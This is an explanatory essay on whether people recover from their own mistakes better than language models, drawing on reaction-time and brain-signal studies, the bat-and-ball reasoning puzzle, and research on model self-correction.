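# Error detection and self-correction as the difference between human and machine robustness

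## The argument that people recover from mistakes and machines do not

In self-correction, a person or machine notices its own mistake and fixes it. People do this all day, mostly without remarking on it. The writer Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). During a power cut, he told himself that it didn't matter because he would just play some video game in the meantime, then broke off with an "oh". He already knew that the game needed electricity, but he had first responded out of old habit, and he corrected himself within the same thought.

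People disagree about how far to rely on AI systems, and part of the dispute is now whether these systems catch their own mistakes as people do. The dispute is mostly about language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and that answer a question by making such predictions one after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser, and sees the results. Critics call these systems brittle, meaning that they do well on a task until some small change in it makes them fail. A system that copes with such changes is robust.

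### The charge, the answer and the reply

People who call AI models brittle usually start with a simple variation on a familiar problem. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described one in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in 2026. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to school arithmetic problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell concludes that any internal picture of the world these systems have is unlike ours.

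*BrainBench* (2026) gives a more everyday example. Walking to a nearby destination is usually sensible, but not if the destination is a car wash. Models averaged 40% accuracy on questions with an unstated physical constraint of this kind. *BrainBench* attributes the failures to habit, with the more common pattern overriding the models' knowledge that a car must be present to be washed. Sotala's mistake in the power cut was very similar, up to the point where Sotala noticed it.

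The usual answer to the charge is that people fail too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in *The rise of reasoning machines*, on his site Interconnects, "I say humans are just pattern matching too." *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a system's errors show that it doesn't understand, then people don't understand either, and links to a collection of dozens of studies of human error. Sensitivity to wording doesn't separate people from machines either, since, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) concede in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the phrasing of a question in an opinion poll can change the answers drastically. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models both match patterns in everyday causal reasoning because the method suits the problems people mostly meet. On this view, the method is sensible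 even though it occasionally fails when a pattern misleads.

One way to resist this is to argue that human and machine errors differ in kind. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. The reply from recovery is about what happens after the first attempt, rather than how first attempts compare.

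Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They write that after forming a preliminary judgment, people monitor their own uncertainty, look for errors and hold back where necessary. Psychologists call this monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition, and the three argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (May 2026), Walter Quattrociocchi grants that people can also be wrong, but argues that the deeper problem is that a model cannot know when it is wrong, revise a belief or check its output against the world.

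In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) draw the same contrast between people, who often catch mistakes "mid-stream", and models, whose second attempts in the experiment tended to repeat the fault of the first. They tested eight models and no people, so the claim about people comes from earlier psychology.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, linked self-correction to robustness in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. They were discussing how a teenager learning to drive can self-correct without a teacher. Sutskever attributed this to the driver's immediate sense of how well the driving is going, and he called the robustness of people "staggering".

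The reply combines three claims from these authors, none of whom states all three: people get things wrong at the first attempt, as models do; people notice and repair their mistakes, but models don't; and this difference explains why people are robust and models are brittle.

1. People recover reliably from their own mistakes.
2. Language models do not.
3. Recovery, more than getting things right the first time, is what robustness should mean.

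Counting can show whether people and models recover from mistakes, but it can't settle on its own what robustness should mean. Mitchell uses the word as AI researchers ordinarily do, to mean accuracy that holds up under simple variations. Anyone who wants it to mean recovery is proposing a different measure and has to argue for it.

Everyday experience is a poor guide to how often people make mistakes, because people don't remember the slips they miss, and the slips they catch don't appear in finished work. Sotala gave five models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the shortest solution. All five made illegal moves. A reader of his post then tried the puzzle under conditions similar to a model's, writing only text, with no pictures and no copying and pasting. The reader found a 15-move solution, as short as an online solver's, but repeatedly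 had to write "oops, I made a mistake" at slips that a person would normally just delete. One reader and five models from early 2025 are too few to establish error rates, but the episode suggests that people overestimate their first-pass accuracy, the share of tasks they get right before any checking or revision.

### Detection, localisation and repair

Recovering from a mistake takes three steps. *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech* (Levelt, 1984) reports 959 self-corrections by 53 people who were asked to describe patterns of coloured dots. One speaker said, "right of pink is a black, er a blue point". The speaker had to notice that something was wrong (detection), identify the colour rather than the direction as the error (localisation), and replace "black" with "blue" (repair). The recovery rate is the share of errors that a person or system repairs before the final result, and a system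 with a high rate is recoverable.

When people detect an error in their speech, they can usually locate it almost at once, because the wrong word is only a syllable or two back. In longer work, locating the error can be a separate step. For example, a bookkeeper whose columns disagree knows there is an error but may need an hour to find the line.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair separately in three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct more than it detects because, when asked to check its work, it may solve the problem again and sometimes get it right. That is closer to a second attempt than to Sotala's "oh". Li scored detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every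 solution wrong would have scored 100%.

Researchers disagree about which step of self-correction holds models back. Ryo Kamoi, who surveyed the literature with colleagues, names detection as the bottleneck in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) names localisation instead, citing earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could repair an error once they had its location but could not reliably find it. The evidence leans towards localisation, at least where answers are plainly right or wrong. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o-mini that its answer was wrong, without saying where, and gave it up to three more attempts. It fixed 16.9% of the answers. When given hints that pointed to the suspect words, it did nearly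 as well as when it was given the true locations.

A model can also find an error and fail to fix it. When Sotala asked Claude about the seventh move of its puzzle solution, Claude noticed that the piece was already on the square it was supposed to move to. It then suggested a different move, which was also illegal.

To study the steps one at a time, experimenters often inject errors, meaning they place mistakes in a model's text themselves, as *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) does. The experimenter then knows exactly where the error is, but a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own.

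### What a review can spoil

A reviewer can also mistake a correct answer for a wrong one and ruin it. The damage rate is the share of correct answers that a review makes wrong. Sutskever describes a programming version of the problem, in which a model's fix for one bug introduces a second, and when the user points out the second, the new fix brings back the first. People do something similar on a smaller scale. *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983), his longer study of the same recordings, notes that many repairs were themselves incorrect and led to further repairs.

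The arithmetic is simple and slightly surprising. Write *a* for first-pass accuracy, *r* for the recovery rate and *d* for the damage rate. Accuracy after the review is then

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

so the review helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *ad*. Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers. A system that was right 60% of the time rises to 69%. A system that was right 90% of the time falls to 88.5%, because it has few errors left to repair and many correct answers to lose. The better a system is to begin with, the less damage it can afford, and a recovery rate on its own doesn't reveal whether the checking was worth doing. Li's study, which put only wrong solutions through correction, could not have picked up damage at all.

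### Help from outside

Intrinsic self-correction uses no information from outside the person or the model. External feedback is an outside signal that something is wrong, such as a failed test, a measurement or a colleague's objection. The difference matters when reading claims about models. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models reason in separate steps, find the first faulty one and start again from the last good one. They report gains of 20–40% from self-correction when an outside judge with access to the truth had already declared the reasoning wrong. The models located and repaired the errors, but the judge detected that there were any. Many studies found that models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without such help.

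The distinction between unaided correction and correction with external feedback matters just as much for claims about people, and the argument that people recover from mistakes often overlooks it. Schneier and Sanders cite hospital staff counting instruments after surgery, double-entry bookkeeping, copyediting and appeal courts as examples of how good people have become at correcting human mistakes. All of these are external feedback, and most exist because unaided people did not catch enough mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise compare human judgment, which they describe as getting continual feedback from the world, other people and institutions, with a model that has only its text. Even the teenage driver, who has no teacher, gets feedback from the road every second. A fair comparison would give people and models the same help, either none or access to tests, tools and colleagues.

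### What the reply concedes

The original argument was that models lack understanding because they fail on simple variations of a problem. Anyone who replies that people recover from their mistakes can no longer draw that inference, because they have granted that people who understand also fail at the first attempt. A wrong answer about kiwis is then weak evidence unless the error persists. This claim is narrower than Mitchell's but in one respect better, because researchers can test it directly. They can give people and models the same task with the same help, then count the errors each group notices, locates and repairs, and the correct answers each group spoils.

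Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the difference lies in what a language model is, so they would probably not accept that it comes down to counting. In their view, a model that produces "I'm not sure" has no internal signal of confidence behind the phrase, and making the model larger does not change the underlying computation. However, the claim that models lack metacognition entirely is hard to defend if metacognition means something a system does. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds that models show some functional metacognition, with substantial gaps, and notes the view that they merely reproduce patterns from their training text. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find that people and models can look quite alike in this respect, though many differences remain.

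Weatherhead and colleagues, who are critical of the models, require only that a model's outputs show it has weighed the constraints and changed its answer accordingly, not that its internal processes resemble a person's. This seems the right standard for deciding whether to rely on a model. By this standard, a model can recover from a mistake even if it does so by imitating people who recover from theirs.

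Training might close this gap. Sutskever explains that developers commonly train a reasoning model by having it work through a problem in thousands of steps, grading the finished solution, and using that score as the training signal for every step. This procedure doesn't identify where the work went wrong. He expects developers to add a value function, which estimates how well the work is going before it is finished. He credits the teenage driver with this ability, and he takes its existence in people as proof that someone can build it.

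Sotala was more doubtful. Developers can train a model out of any particular error, he argued, but if it has no general ability to catch errors, longer reasoning only gives it more chances to make them. He first gave a probability of about 70% that reasoning models left the overall picture unchanged, but cut it to 30% at most after discussion with his readers. The reader who had worked through the sliding puzzle by hand also gave it to o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, which solved it by writing a search program.

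## People who press the wrong key

The best evidence that people recover from their own mistakes comes from experiments with very easy tasks. In a typical choice reaction-time task, volunteers press a key with the right thumb if a light on a screen is blue and with the left thumb if it is yellow. Almost nobody would get this wrong with plenty of time, so experimenters ask volunteers to hurry, and the volunteers occasionally press the wrong key.

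The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt (1966) gave people tasks with four and with ten possible responses, and found that they corrected a wrong press 100–150 milliseconds faster than they made comparable correct responses. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review by Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), reports that his volunteers could correct most of their errors with no outside signal. Volunteers with ten keys must have had the correct response ready, because knowing that a press was wrong identifies the right key only when there are two keys.

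### How a correction can be so fast

In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, a correct response came 382 milliseconds after the signal appeared, while a correction came 179 milliseconds after the wrong press. A thumb muscle needs at least 70 milliseconds to close a key, so the command to correct must have reached the thumb within about 110 milliseconds of the error.

*Time Course of Error Detection and Correction in Humans* (Rodríguez-Fornells, Kurzbuch and Münte, 2002) estimated when the brain starts to correct a wrong key press. Sixteen people saw rows of five letters and pressed a left or right key depending on whether the middle letter was H or S. Electrical activity over the brain areas that prepare hand movements gave two estimates of when the correction began, 68 and 8 milliseconds before the wrong key went down. The corrections took 212 milliseconds on average, about as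 long as the second press took in a separate group who had planned from the start to press one key and then the other (214 milliseconds).

People correct a wrong key press too quickly to have seen or felt it and then thought again. Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues explain this speed by proposing that the brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the hand and compares it with the response that the letter calls for. A mismatch triggers a command to stop and, if the finger has already gone too far, a command to make the right movement.

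The stop command often works. Before a correct press, electrodes on the thumbs sometimes pick up a twitch in the wrong thumb that is too weak to close the key. In one study that Vidal and colleagues discuss, young adults pressed the wrong key on 3.5% of trials and twitched the wrong thumb on another 10%, so they stopped about three quarters of their errors before the key closed. Children of 8 and 12 made nearly three times as many errors of both sorts but stopped about the same proportion, so they were less accurate because they started more wrong movements, not because their checking was worse. Hurrying does make the checking worse. In another experiment, people stopped 93% of their errors when they aimed for accuracy and 71% when they aimed for speed.

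Why should the right answer be available so soon after the wrong one? Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, explain this with a standard model in which a person adds up evidence until there is enough to act on. Write *v* for the running total. At each moment it changes by

δ + *cW*,

where δ is the average pull of the evidence and *cW* is random noise. The person presses the right key if the total reaches an upper limit θ, and the wrong key if it falls to −θ. People in a hurry set θ low, so that noise alone can sometimes carry the total to the wrong limit. But evidence that the eyes have already taken in is still arriving, and because δ is positive, the total tends to climb back towards the right answer. After a correct press, the same pull simply confirms the choice. Rabbitt compared the process to votes in a committee that acts before all of them are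 in: as the rest arrive, "a more accurate consensus will accumulate".

On this account, a fast correction is a late result of the original decision and involves little that resembles a review. It is also hard to suppress. Yeung and Summerfield report corrections within 10–20 milliseconds of the error, and corrections by people who had been told not to make any.

### Two signals in the brain

When someone presses the wrong key, electrodes on the scalp pick up two changes in voltage. The error-related negativity is a dip over the front and middle of the head that peaks 50–100 milliseconds after the press. It starts before the key registers, and it doesn't depend on feeling the movement, since it also appeared in a patient who had lost bodily feedback from her hands to nerve damage. The error positivity is a rise further back on the head, roughly 200–500 milliseconds after the error.

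Researchers still disagree about what the error-related negativity reflects. It may reflect a mismatch between the movement and the right response, or a conflict between two movements under way at once. Correct responses produce a smaller version of it, which Vidal and colleagues take as evidence that the monitoring is continuous. In the letter experiment it appeared after the correction had begun, so it can't be what triggers the correction.

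The error positivity is more closely tied than the error-related negativity to whether people notice an error. The clearest cases come from tasks in which people must look away from a flash of light but often glance at it first. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* reports that people immediately corrected 75% of these errors with a second eye movement, but noticed only about half of the errors. They corrected 93% of the errors they didn't notice and 64% of those they did. In a similar experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, the error-related negativity was equally large whether or not people noticed the error, while the error positivity was robust only when they did. Some other studies have found that noticing affects both signals.

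Brain damage can also separate the two signals. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, tested seven patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The early signal barely differed between their errors and their correct responses, yet they reported their errors about as accurately as healthy people did. The group was small, but the result agrees with the eye-movement experiments in suggesting that correcting and noticing errors are partly separate abilities.

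The quickest and most reliable human corrections need no deliberate monitoring and can happen without the person noticing the error, which complicates the case that Quattrociocchi and colleagues make for human metacognition.

### How often people notice

Researchers measure whether people consciously notice their errors by having them either judge every response as right or wrong or press an extra button after an error. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, warn that the extra button can make people less inclined to report errors, especially when the next signal comes quickly.

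Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, scanned the brains of 402 people during a task that provokes errors. People saw a series of colour names and pressed a button if the word and its ink differed, such as "red" in green ink, but held back if they matched. Only 150 of the 1,050 words matched, so pressing became a habit, and people held back only 53.6% of the times they should have. They could report an error by pressing a different button for the next word, and by this measure they were aware of 86.5% of their errors. Several brain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, were more active after errors that people noticed than after errors they missed.

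Individual error detection rates ranged from about 22% to 99%, and two decisions by the researchers probably raised the average. They left out 37 people who never reported an error, and counted any departure from the usual pattern of presses as a sign of noticing. If those 37 had noticed nothing, the average would be about 79%, which is still high.

These volunteers could only notice their errors, because nobody can take back a press that should not have happened. Vidal and colleagues open their review with a fatal example of the same problem. In August 1985 a French traffic controller signalled a train to leave on a single line while another was still coming the other way. He realised his error almost immediately and knew what would have put it right, but he had no means of reaching the driver, and 35 people died in the collision.

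People notice fewer of their errors when the rules are more complicated. Kirschner and colleagues had 63 people judge whether numbers were above or below 55, with a separate response for 49, for 62 and for any number that repeated the one before. The participants got 13% of trials wrong and noticed 58% of their errors. In *The influence of error detection and error significance*, which also used a complex choice task, people reported about half of their errors.

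### Does slowing down help?

People usually respond more slowly on the trial after an error. Rabbitt saw this in 1966, and psychologists call it post-error slowing. The natural explanation is that people are being careful, which should also make them more accurate. Some studies do find that accuracy improves, but others find no change or a decline.

The rival explanation is that an error is a rare and startling event that distracts people from what comes next. Vidal and colleagues think both explanations are right, at different moments. In one experiment they cite, people were less accurate after an error when the next signal came soon, but tended to be more accurate when it came later, after the distraction had worn off and only the caution remained. Errors don't always slow the next response, however. In a later experiment by Rabbitt and a colleague, people were not slow after an error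 if the new signal called for the response they should have made the time before.

People slow down only slightly after an error, whatever the cause. In Kirschner and colleagues' number task, people slowed by 11.5 milliseconds after errors they noticed and not at all after errors they missed, and their accuracy did not reliably improve in either case. Maier and colleagues' patients had no trouble noticing their errors but did not become more accurate afterwards. So noticing an error does not guarantee better performance on the next attempt, even in a task this simple.

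### When the task needs inference

Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, used a task that takes more thought. Four targets, for example a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird, stayed on the screen throughout. On each trial two more items appeared. If one of them matched a target in both colour and kind, that target was the answer. Otherwise, the answer was the target that shared neither colour nor kind with either item. People chose under time pressure and then said whether they had been right.

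The 21 volunteers got 18% of trials wrong and noticed 69% of their errors. Under the rule where the answer was the missing target, they noticed 87% of their errors, much as in the colour-word task. Under the matching rule, they noticed 49%. People were not guessing, although Niessen and colleagues describe 49% as chance level. They rated 99% of their correct answers under the matching rule as correct, and they chose a "maybe" option in only 4% of all ratings. When they missed an error, they were mostly confident that their answer was correct.

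A second experiment, with 20 new volunteers, showed where the unnoticed errors came from. Suppose the two items are a green ice cream and a red bird. The correct answer is the green ice cream. Someone who overlooks the match and looks for the missing target will choose the blue ball, since neither item is blue or a ball. That choice is correct under the wrong rule. About 76% of the errors on matching trials were of this kind, and people noticed only 36% of them. Comparing what they did with what they meant to do would have revealed no mismatch.

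In simpler tasks, people who press the wrong key in a hurry usually respond faster than when they get it right. Here errors took 1,672 milliseconds and correct answers 1,399, which Niessen and colleagues read as a sign that people had difficulty thinking rather than that they pressed too soon. People slowed down by about 30 milliseconds after an error and then did slightly worse, with 71.3% correct against 74.4% after a correct answer. The time limit may explain the lower accuracy, because slower responses were more likely to exceed it. The samples were small, and rating every answer draws more attention to errors than everyday life does.

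### Errors of execution and errors of judgment

In an error of execution, a person knows the right response, or is about to know it, but does something else. In an error of judgment, the person is mistaken about what the right response is. Most errors studied in Rabbitt's tradition are errors of execution, because the tasks use clear signals and a simple rule that people have practised.

When Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues removed about 70% of the dots that made up the middle letter, people pressed wrong keys as early as before but began correcting them later, because they could start only once they had worked out what the letter was. Rabbitt and a colleague found that a less natural pairing of signals and keys slowed people's correct responses but not their corrections, presumably because they had already chosen the right key by then.

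Skilled typists can find and correct their errors with their hands covered and the text hidden, according to research by Rabbitt cited in *What is left after an error?* They know which word they meant to type. But a typist who believes that "separate" is spelled "seperate" will hit every key as intended, so there is no slip to notice.

Yeung and Summerfield doubt that findings from brief, separate decisions will carry over to activities like cycling down a winding lane, where deciding and checking are not separate stages. Their model also suggests a more basic limit. It produces corrections because δ is positive, meaning that the evidence a person continues to gather favours the right answer. If the evidence is too poor to favour either answer, δ is close to zero, and people are often unsure but seldom certain that they have made a mistake. If they have misunderstood the problem, δ is in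 effect negative. Later evidence then supports the same wrong answer as the early evidence, and they may only grow surer of it.

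## People who give the wrong answer to a reasoning problem

A short puzzle about prices misleads most people in this way. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people say 10 cents, and they say it quickly and confidently. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Write *x* for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1, so

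*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10,

which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs five cents.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. Almost any adult can do the arithmetic that shows this is wrong, so the puzzle is a good test of whether people check their own answers. Shane Frederick included it in his 2005 cognitive reflection test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer that people can reject if they stop to think.

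### A second chance at eight trick questions

Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight questions of this kind online. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% of people correctly answered that the hammer costs $15, while 67% said $30. In another, a basket holds 60 apples, and green apples are a third as common as red ones. Only 14% correctly answered that 15 are green, while 66% said 20. In a third, Rachel is both the 15th tallest and the 15th shortest girl in her class. More people said the class had 30 girls than gave the correct answer, 29.

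The mean score was 2.7 out of eight. People's errors were very similar. Summing the published rates for the eight questions gives an average of 5.3 errors per person, of which about 3.7 were the most common wrong answer to the question.

The participants then answered other questions about their beliefs and preferences. Afterward, the researchers showed them which of their earlier answers were wrong and gave them an unexpected chance to correct them. The mean score rose to 3.9. On average, people corrected about 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, or 23%. They did not have to find the errors themselves, and they could not lower their scores because they were revising only wrong answers.

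This is close to the 17% that GPT-4o-mini reached with the same kind of help, although the questions were different and the model had more attempts.

The five researchers had disagreed about what the test measures. Frederick had suggested that it measures a disposition to stop and think, while Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that it is only a mathematics test. The second chance helped to separate the two possibilities. They used people's original and second-chance scores together to predict how they would do on other tests. For trick questions with little or no mathematics, the original score had a weight of 0.48 and the second-chance score 0.08. For plain arithmetic, the weights were 0.11 and 0.55. So catching a tempting error unprompted and fixing it after being told are partly different abilities, and the second depends much more on skill at arithmetic.

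The 23% covers only errors in people's first answers. Somebody who thought of $30 for the hammer, had doubts and typed $15 counts as having made no error. The recovery rate could therefore be higher if it included mistakes that people caught before answering.

### Defending ten cents

Why did more than three quarters of the errors remain after people were told plainly that their answers were wrong? Andrew Meyer and Frederick had already run a long series of experiments on the bat-and-ball problem alone. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog, describes them.

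Warnings helped a little. In one comparison, 13% of people solved the problem with no warning and 23% solved it when they read "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". With other wordings and groups, the effect ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17. People who had never thought to check may have needed more than a general reminder, so in eight further experiments, with 7,766 people, Meyer and Frederick tested a more direct hint, that the answer was not 10 cents. The hint raised the success rate by 17 to 23 points when it appeared with the problem, and by 16 to 22 points when it appeared after people had answered. Many people still failed, and in some experiments most did.

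Meyer and Frederick divide the people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem into the "careless", who switch to five cents when they learn that they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who can't or won't find the right answer even then. The distinction is useful because a reminder to check can help someone who is careless, but someone who doesn't see how the problem works needs an explanation.

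Researchers gave people the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and many still got it wrong. When asked to consider whether the ball might cost five cents, 31% answered correctly, more than twice as many as without the suggestion. When told to enter five cents, 77% did. Some of the rest probably weren't reading, as in any online survey, but some still answered 10 cents, the usual wrong answer.

Part of the explanation is that people judge the same two numbers differently when they have worked them out themselves. *The perks of having second thoughts*, a CUHK Business School article about the research, describes an experiment by Meyer and Frederick. They told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone thought so. Another group worked out the prices from a version of the puzzle, and most of them also arrived at $100 and $10. Three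 quarters of this group then argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100.

Meyer concludes that once people have made a mistake, the reasoning that would expose it "is often corrupted". A less dramatic reading is that the second group had a reason to believe the prices differed by $100 that the first group lacked, because the puzzle had just told them so. Even so, they trusted their answer over a subtraction in front of them that they could certainly do.

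People do seem to check their answers, but only roughly, so whether they catch a mistake depends heavily on how wrong it looks. A bat at $1.00 and a ball at 10 cents differ by 90 cents, which is close enough to a dollar to pass at a glance. Meyer and Frederick tested this idea by reducing the price difference stated in the problem. If the bat costs only 10 cents more than the ball, the usual shortcut gives a ball at $1.00 and a bat at 10 cents, which is obviously wrong because the bat should cost more. As the difference shrank, people slowed down, and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%.

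Telling people about one error does little to prevent the next. In *You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020), people solved 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and 15 easy control versions over three blocks. Half of them learned in the middle block whether their answers were right. On average, this feedback did not improve their accuracy more than repetition alone did. A few people did improve consistently. They had hesitated more over the tricky problems from the start, and they thought longer after learning that they were wrong.

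Meyer expects the same stubbornness in financial decisions, where an easy calculation often gives a plausible wrong answer. Suppose someone borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year. The repayments total $120, which looks like 20% annual interest. But the borrower returns most of the money well before the end of the year, so the effective annual rate is 41.3%. Based on the bat-and-ball results, Meyer predicts that people would stick with 20% even after someone had explained the point about timing, but he reports no test of this.

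### A fast answer, then a slow one

To count the mistakes that people catch for themselves, researchers need to see the answer that came to mind first. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response method for this in 2011. A person answers a problem as fast as possible, then sees it again and takes as long as they need to give a final answer. No one tells them whether the fast answer was right, so any improvement is intrinsic self-correction.

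*Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 147 native French speakers on three kinds of reasoning problem. The first was a reworded version of the bat-and-ball problem. A park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children, so there are 20 children, not 40. The second described a strong person drawn at random from a group of 996 writers and 4 construction workers. People tend to guess that this person is a construction worker, though a writer is far more likely. The third introduced someone like Kadin, who studied astronomy and likes science fiction. People tend to think Kadin is more likely to be both a longshoreman and a stargazer than to be a longshoreman, which is impossible because anyone who is both is a longshoreman.

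The researchers wanted the first answer to involve as little thought as possible. Before each problem, people memorised a pattern of four dots on a three-by-three grid. They then had three, five or eight seconds to answer, depending on the kind of problem, while holding the pattern in mind. After picking out the pattern from four options, they saw the same problem again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

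Each problem could end in one of four ways, since the fast answer and the final answer could each be right or wrong. Half of the participants were about to receive training, and the other half served as a control group. The results before the training were as follows.

| Fast answer | Final answer | Training group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 43% | 51% |
| Wrong | Right | 19% | 16% |
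| Right | Wrong | 6% | 6% |
| Right | Right | 32% | 27% |

Franiatte and colleagues report the first row, and the other rows are estimates from their accuracy figures. In the training group, for example, people's fast answer was right on 37.8% of problems, and both their fast and later answers were wrong on 43.0%. On the remaining 19.2%, they were wrong at first and then right.

The recovery rate was therefore about 31% in the training group (19.2 out of 62.2) and 24% in the control group. People also changed about 15% and 19% of their right answers to wrong ones. Thinking again still raised accuracy, from 38% to 52% in the training group and from 33% to 43% in the control group, because most first answers were wrong. Both recovery rates are far below the three quarters of wrong thumb movements that young adults stop before the key closes.

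Even 24–31% may overstate how often people correct their own reasoning. Participants had eight seconds to answer while remembering a dot pattern, so some probably hadn't understood the question yet and corrected their answers partly by reading it properly. The participants were also unusual in that about 92% had a university degree and 65% had met the bat-and-ball problem before, although leaving those people out did not change the conclusions. In an earlier study with English speakers, about half of whom had degrees, final accuracy before training was 19 points lower than in the French training group.

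Most of the right final answers came from people whose first answer was also right. They gave a little over 60% of the right final answers in both groups in the table, and *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes the proportion across this research as the vast majority. This counts against the traditional view that intuition proposes a wrong answer and careful thought corrects it. Meyer doubts that so many people really intuit the solution. He points out that many of the fast right answers in earlier work came late in an experiment, when people had already seen several versions of the problem and could quickly apply a method they had learned.

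The training consisted of three problems, each followed by a short explanation. In one, a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together, and the banana cost $1.00 more than the apple. The explanation was that if the apple cost 40 cents, the banana would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80. After the training, 83% of people's fast answers were right, up from 38%, and 84% of their final answers were right. By the same arithmetic as before, people corrected about 33% of the wrong fast answers they still gave, against 31% before the training. The training taught them to get the problem right at the first attempt but did not make them noticeably better at catching their mistakes. The control group worked on the same three problems without explanations and was wrong both times as often as before.

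In Thompson's experiments, whether people reconsidered an answer depended largely on how right it felt. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, asked 40 students to judge whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed, such as "Tigers eat meat, and meat-eaters are carnivores, so tigers are carnivores." After each fast judgment, the students rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was to be right. The judgments they later changed had an average rating of 3.9, compared with 5.4 for the ones they kept. They also spent 20 seconds rethinking the judgments they changed and 11 seconds rethinking the ones they kept.

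Stewart and colleagues then asked where the feeling comes from. They slowed the computer mouse on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to each fast response, but the ratings stayed the same. The feeling seems to depend on how easily the answer comes to mind, not how long the person takes to give it.

The feeling that an answer is right is part of the metacognition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute to people. But this feeling depends on how easily the answer comes to mind, which is a poor guide to the truth when a question has a tempting wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" comes to mind at once, so it feels right, and most people see no reason to check it.

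### The same argument under a stranger's name

An inability to tell bad arguments from good ones doesn't fully explain why people fail to catch their errors, as Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They used a trick from experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking for their reasons. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people objected to only 13% of the swaps and otherwise explained a choice they had not made.

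Trouche and colleagues applied this to reasoning. In their first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers, and wrote down a reason for each answer they chose. They then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer beside an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answers.

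On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and argument from a few minutes earlier as the stranger's. They also changed the reminder of the person's earlier answer, showing the right answer to people who had been wrong and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right.

When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Only 32% of those could identify the switched problem, so some of them probably hadn't noticed. The researchers still excluded all of them from the main analysis, to be sure that the remaining participants had believed the argument was a stranger's. They also excluded three people who had switched to a new wrong answer.

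The remaining 108 people rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They did so more often when their original answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%). As a result, 62% of them finished with the right answer, compared with 41% when they had worked alone.

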